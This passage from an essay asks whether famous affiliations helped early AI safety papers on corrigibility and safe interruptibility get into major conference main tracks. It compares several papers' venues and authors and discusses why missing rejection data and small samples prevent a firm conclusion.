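If a famous employer was almost necessary for acceptance to the main track, papers from other places should have had trouble getting in. A few such papers are available for comparison.

| Paper | Where it appeared | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | Workshop at AAAI 2015 | MIRI, FHI |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | UAI 2016, main track | Australian National University, MIRI |
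| *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* | NIPS 2016, main track | ETH Zurich |
| *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | NIPS 2017, main track | EPFL |

*Corrigibility* is weak evidence for the claim about names. It appeared in a workshop, while Orseau and Armstrong's paper on a similar problem, with DeepMind's name on it, was in a main track a year later. But Armstrong brought the Oxford affiliation to both papers, so Oxford's name can't explain the difference, while their content can. *Corrigibility* examined several proposals and concluded that none met all its requirements, which makes for a good workshop paper. Orseau and Armstrong had definitions, theorems, and algorithms that satisfied the definitions. There is also no sign that *Corrigibility* was ever submitted to a main track, so it may never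 have been rejected from one.

The most useful comparison is *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein. Taylor and Fallenstein worked at MIRI. Leike was at the Australian National University and later worked at FHI and DeepMind. The paper is about players in a game, who can learn to predict each other only if their initial beliefs give some probability to what the other will actually do. This is hard to arrange when each player's behaviour depends on predictions about the other. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct a set of strategies that meets this condition.

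UAI accepted this paper in the same year and under the same rules as *Safely Interruptible Agents*, though it had no DeepMind or Oxford affiliation. Two of its three authors came from MIRI, the institute with the least academic prestige of those covered here. So MIRI's researchers could get a paper into a main track when they had a finished mathematical result. The paper also fits the idea that affiliation helped before submission, because Leike had trained with Marcus Hutter, whose theory of general agents was the natural starting point. Leike had a second, prize-winning paper at the same conference, so he was hardly an outsider to UAI's reviewers, though they weren't supposed to see his name.

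*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* came from outside the safety community. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui, Hadrien Hendrikx and Alexandre Maurer worked at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Orseau and Armstrong had studied a single learning agent, but when several agents learn together, one may also learn from interruptions to the others. For example, a warehouse robot might start avoiding the yard because it saw people carry a different robot inside. The EPFL group proposed a new definition for this case and worked out when learning algorithms satisfy it. Their support seems to have come from European and Swiss public research funds, not from the donors who funded much of the work at Berkeley and Oxford.

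The EPFL paper shows that NIPS would accept work on interrupting machines from people outside FHI, MIRI and DeepMind. But it is a poor test of whether prestige helps, because EPFL is one of Europe's leading technical universities and Guerraoui was already well known for his work on distributed computing. The same applies to *Safe Exploration*, which came from ETH Zurich. The EPFL group also benefited from the earlier work of Orseau and Armstrong, who had defined the problem and shown that a main conference would take it seriously.

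These cases count against the claim that a safety paper needed one of a few affiliations to be accepted, but they don't rule out a small advantage. Every main-track paper in the table had at least one author from a strong research university. We would expect this if help before submission mattered, but also if reviewers favoured good universities.

### The missing rejections

Conferences accepted all the main-track papers discussed here, so these papers alone can't show whether affiliation made acceptance easier. We would also need to know what other safety papers researchers submitted in 2016 and 2017, who wrote them and how many the conferences rejected. NIPS publishes records only for accepted papers, so Ibrahim and colleagues excluded conferences of this kind from their study. UAI and IJCAI don't list rejected papers either. If MIRI or an independent researcher had a run of rejections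 in those years, it wouldn't appear in any public record.

Even a complete list of submissions would probably be too short to show whether affiliation made acceptance easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that famous institutions submitted ten safety papers and had five accepted, while everyone else submitted ten and had two accepted. If affiliation made no difference and seven of the twenty papers were going to be accepted regardless, chance alone would give famous institutions at least that large a lead about one time in six. A lead that wasn't due to chance could still come from better papers rather than affiliation.

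Ibrahim and colleagues had the scores and decisions for more than 10,000 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, and still couldn't clearly separate the prestige gap from chance until they added another year. Four papers, or eight with the comparison cases, are too few to separate such a gap from chance.

The authors could add a little information by disclosing whether another conference had first rejected any of the four papers. The conferences may have more information. Cortes and Lawrence still had the scores from 2014 when they revisited them seven years later, but they couldn't release the full data because it would have been hard to conceal who the reviewers and the rejected authors were.
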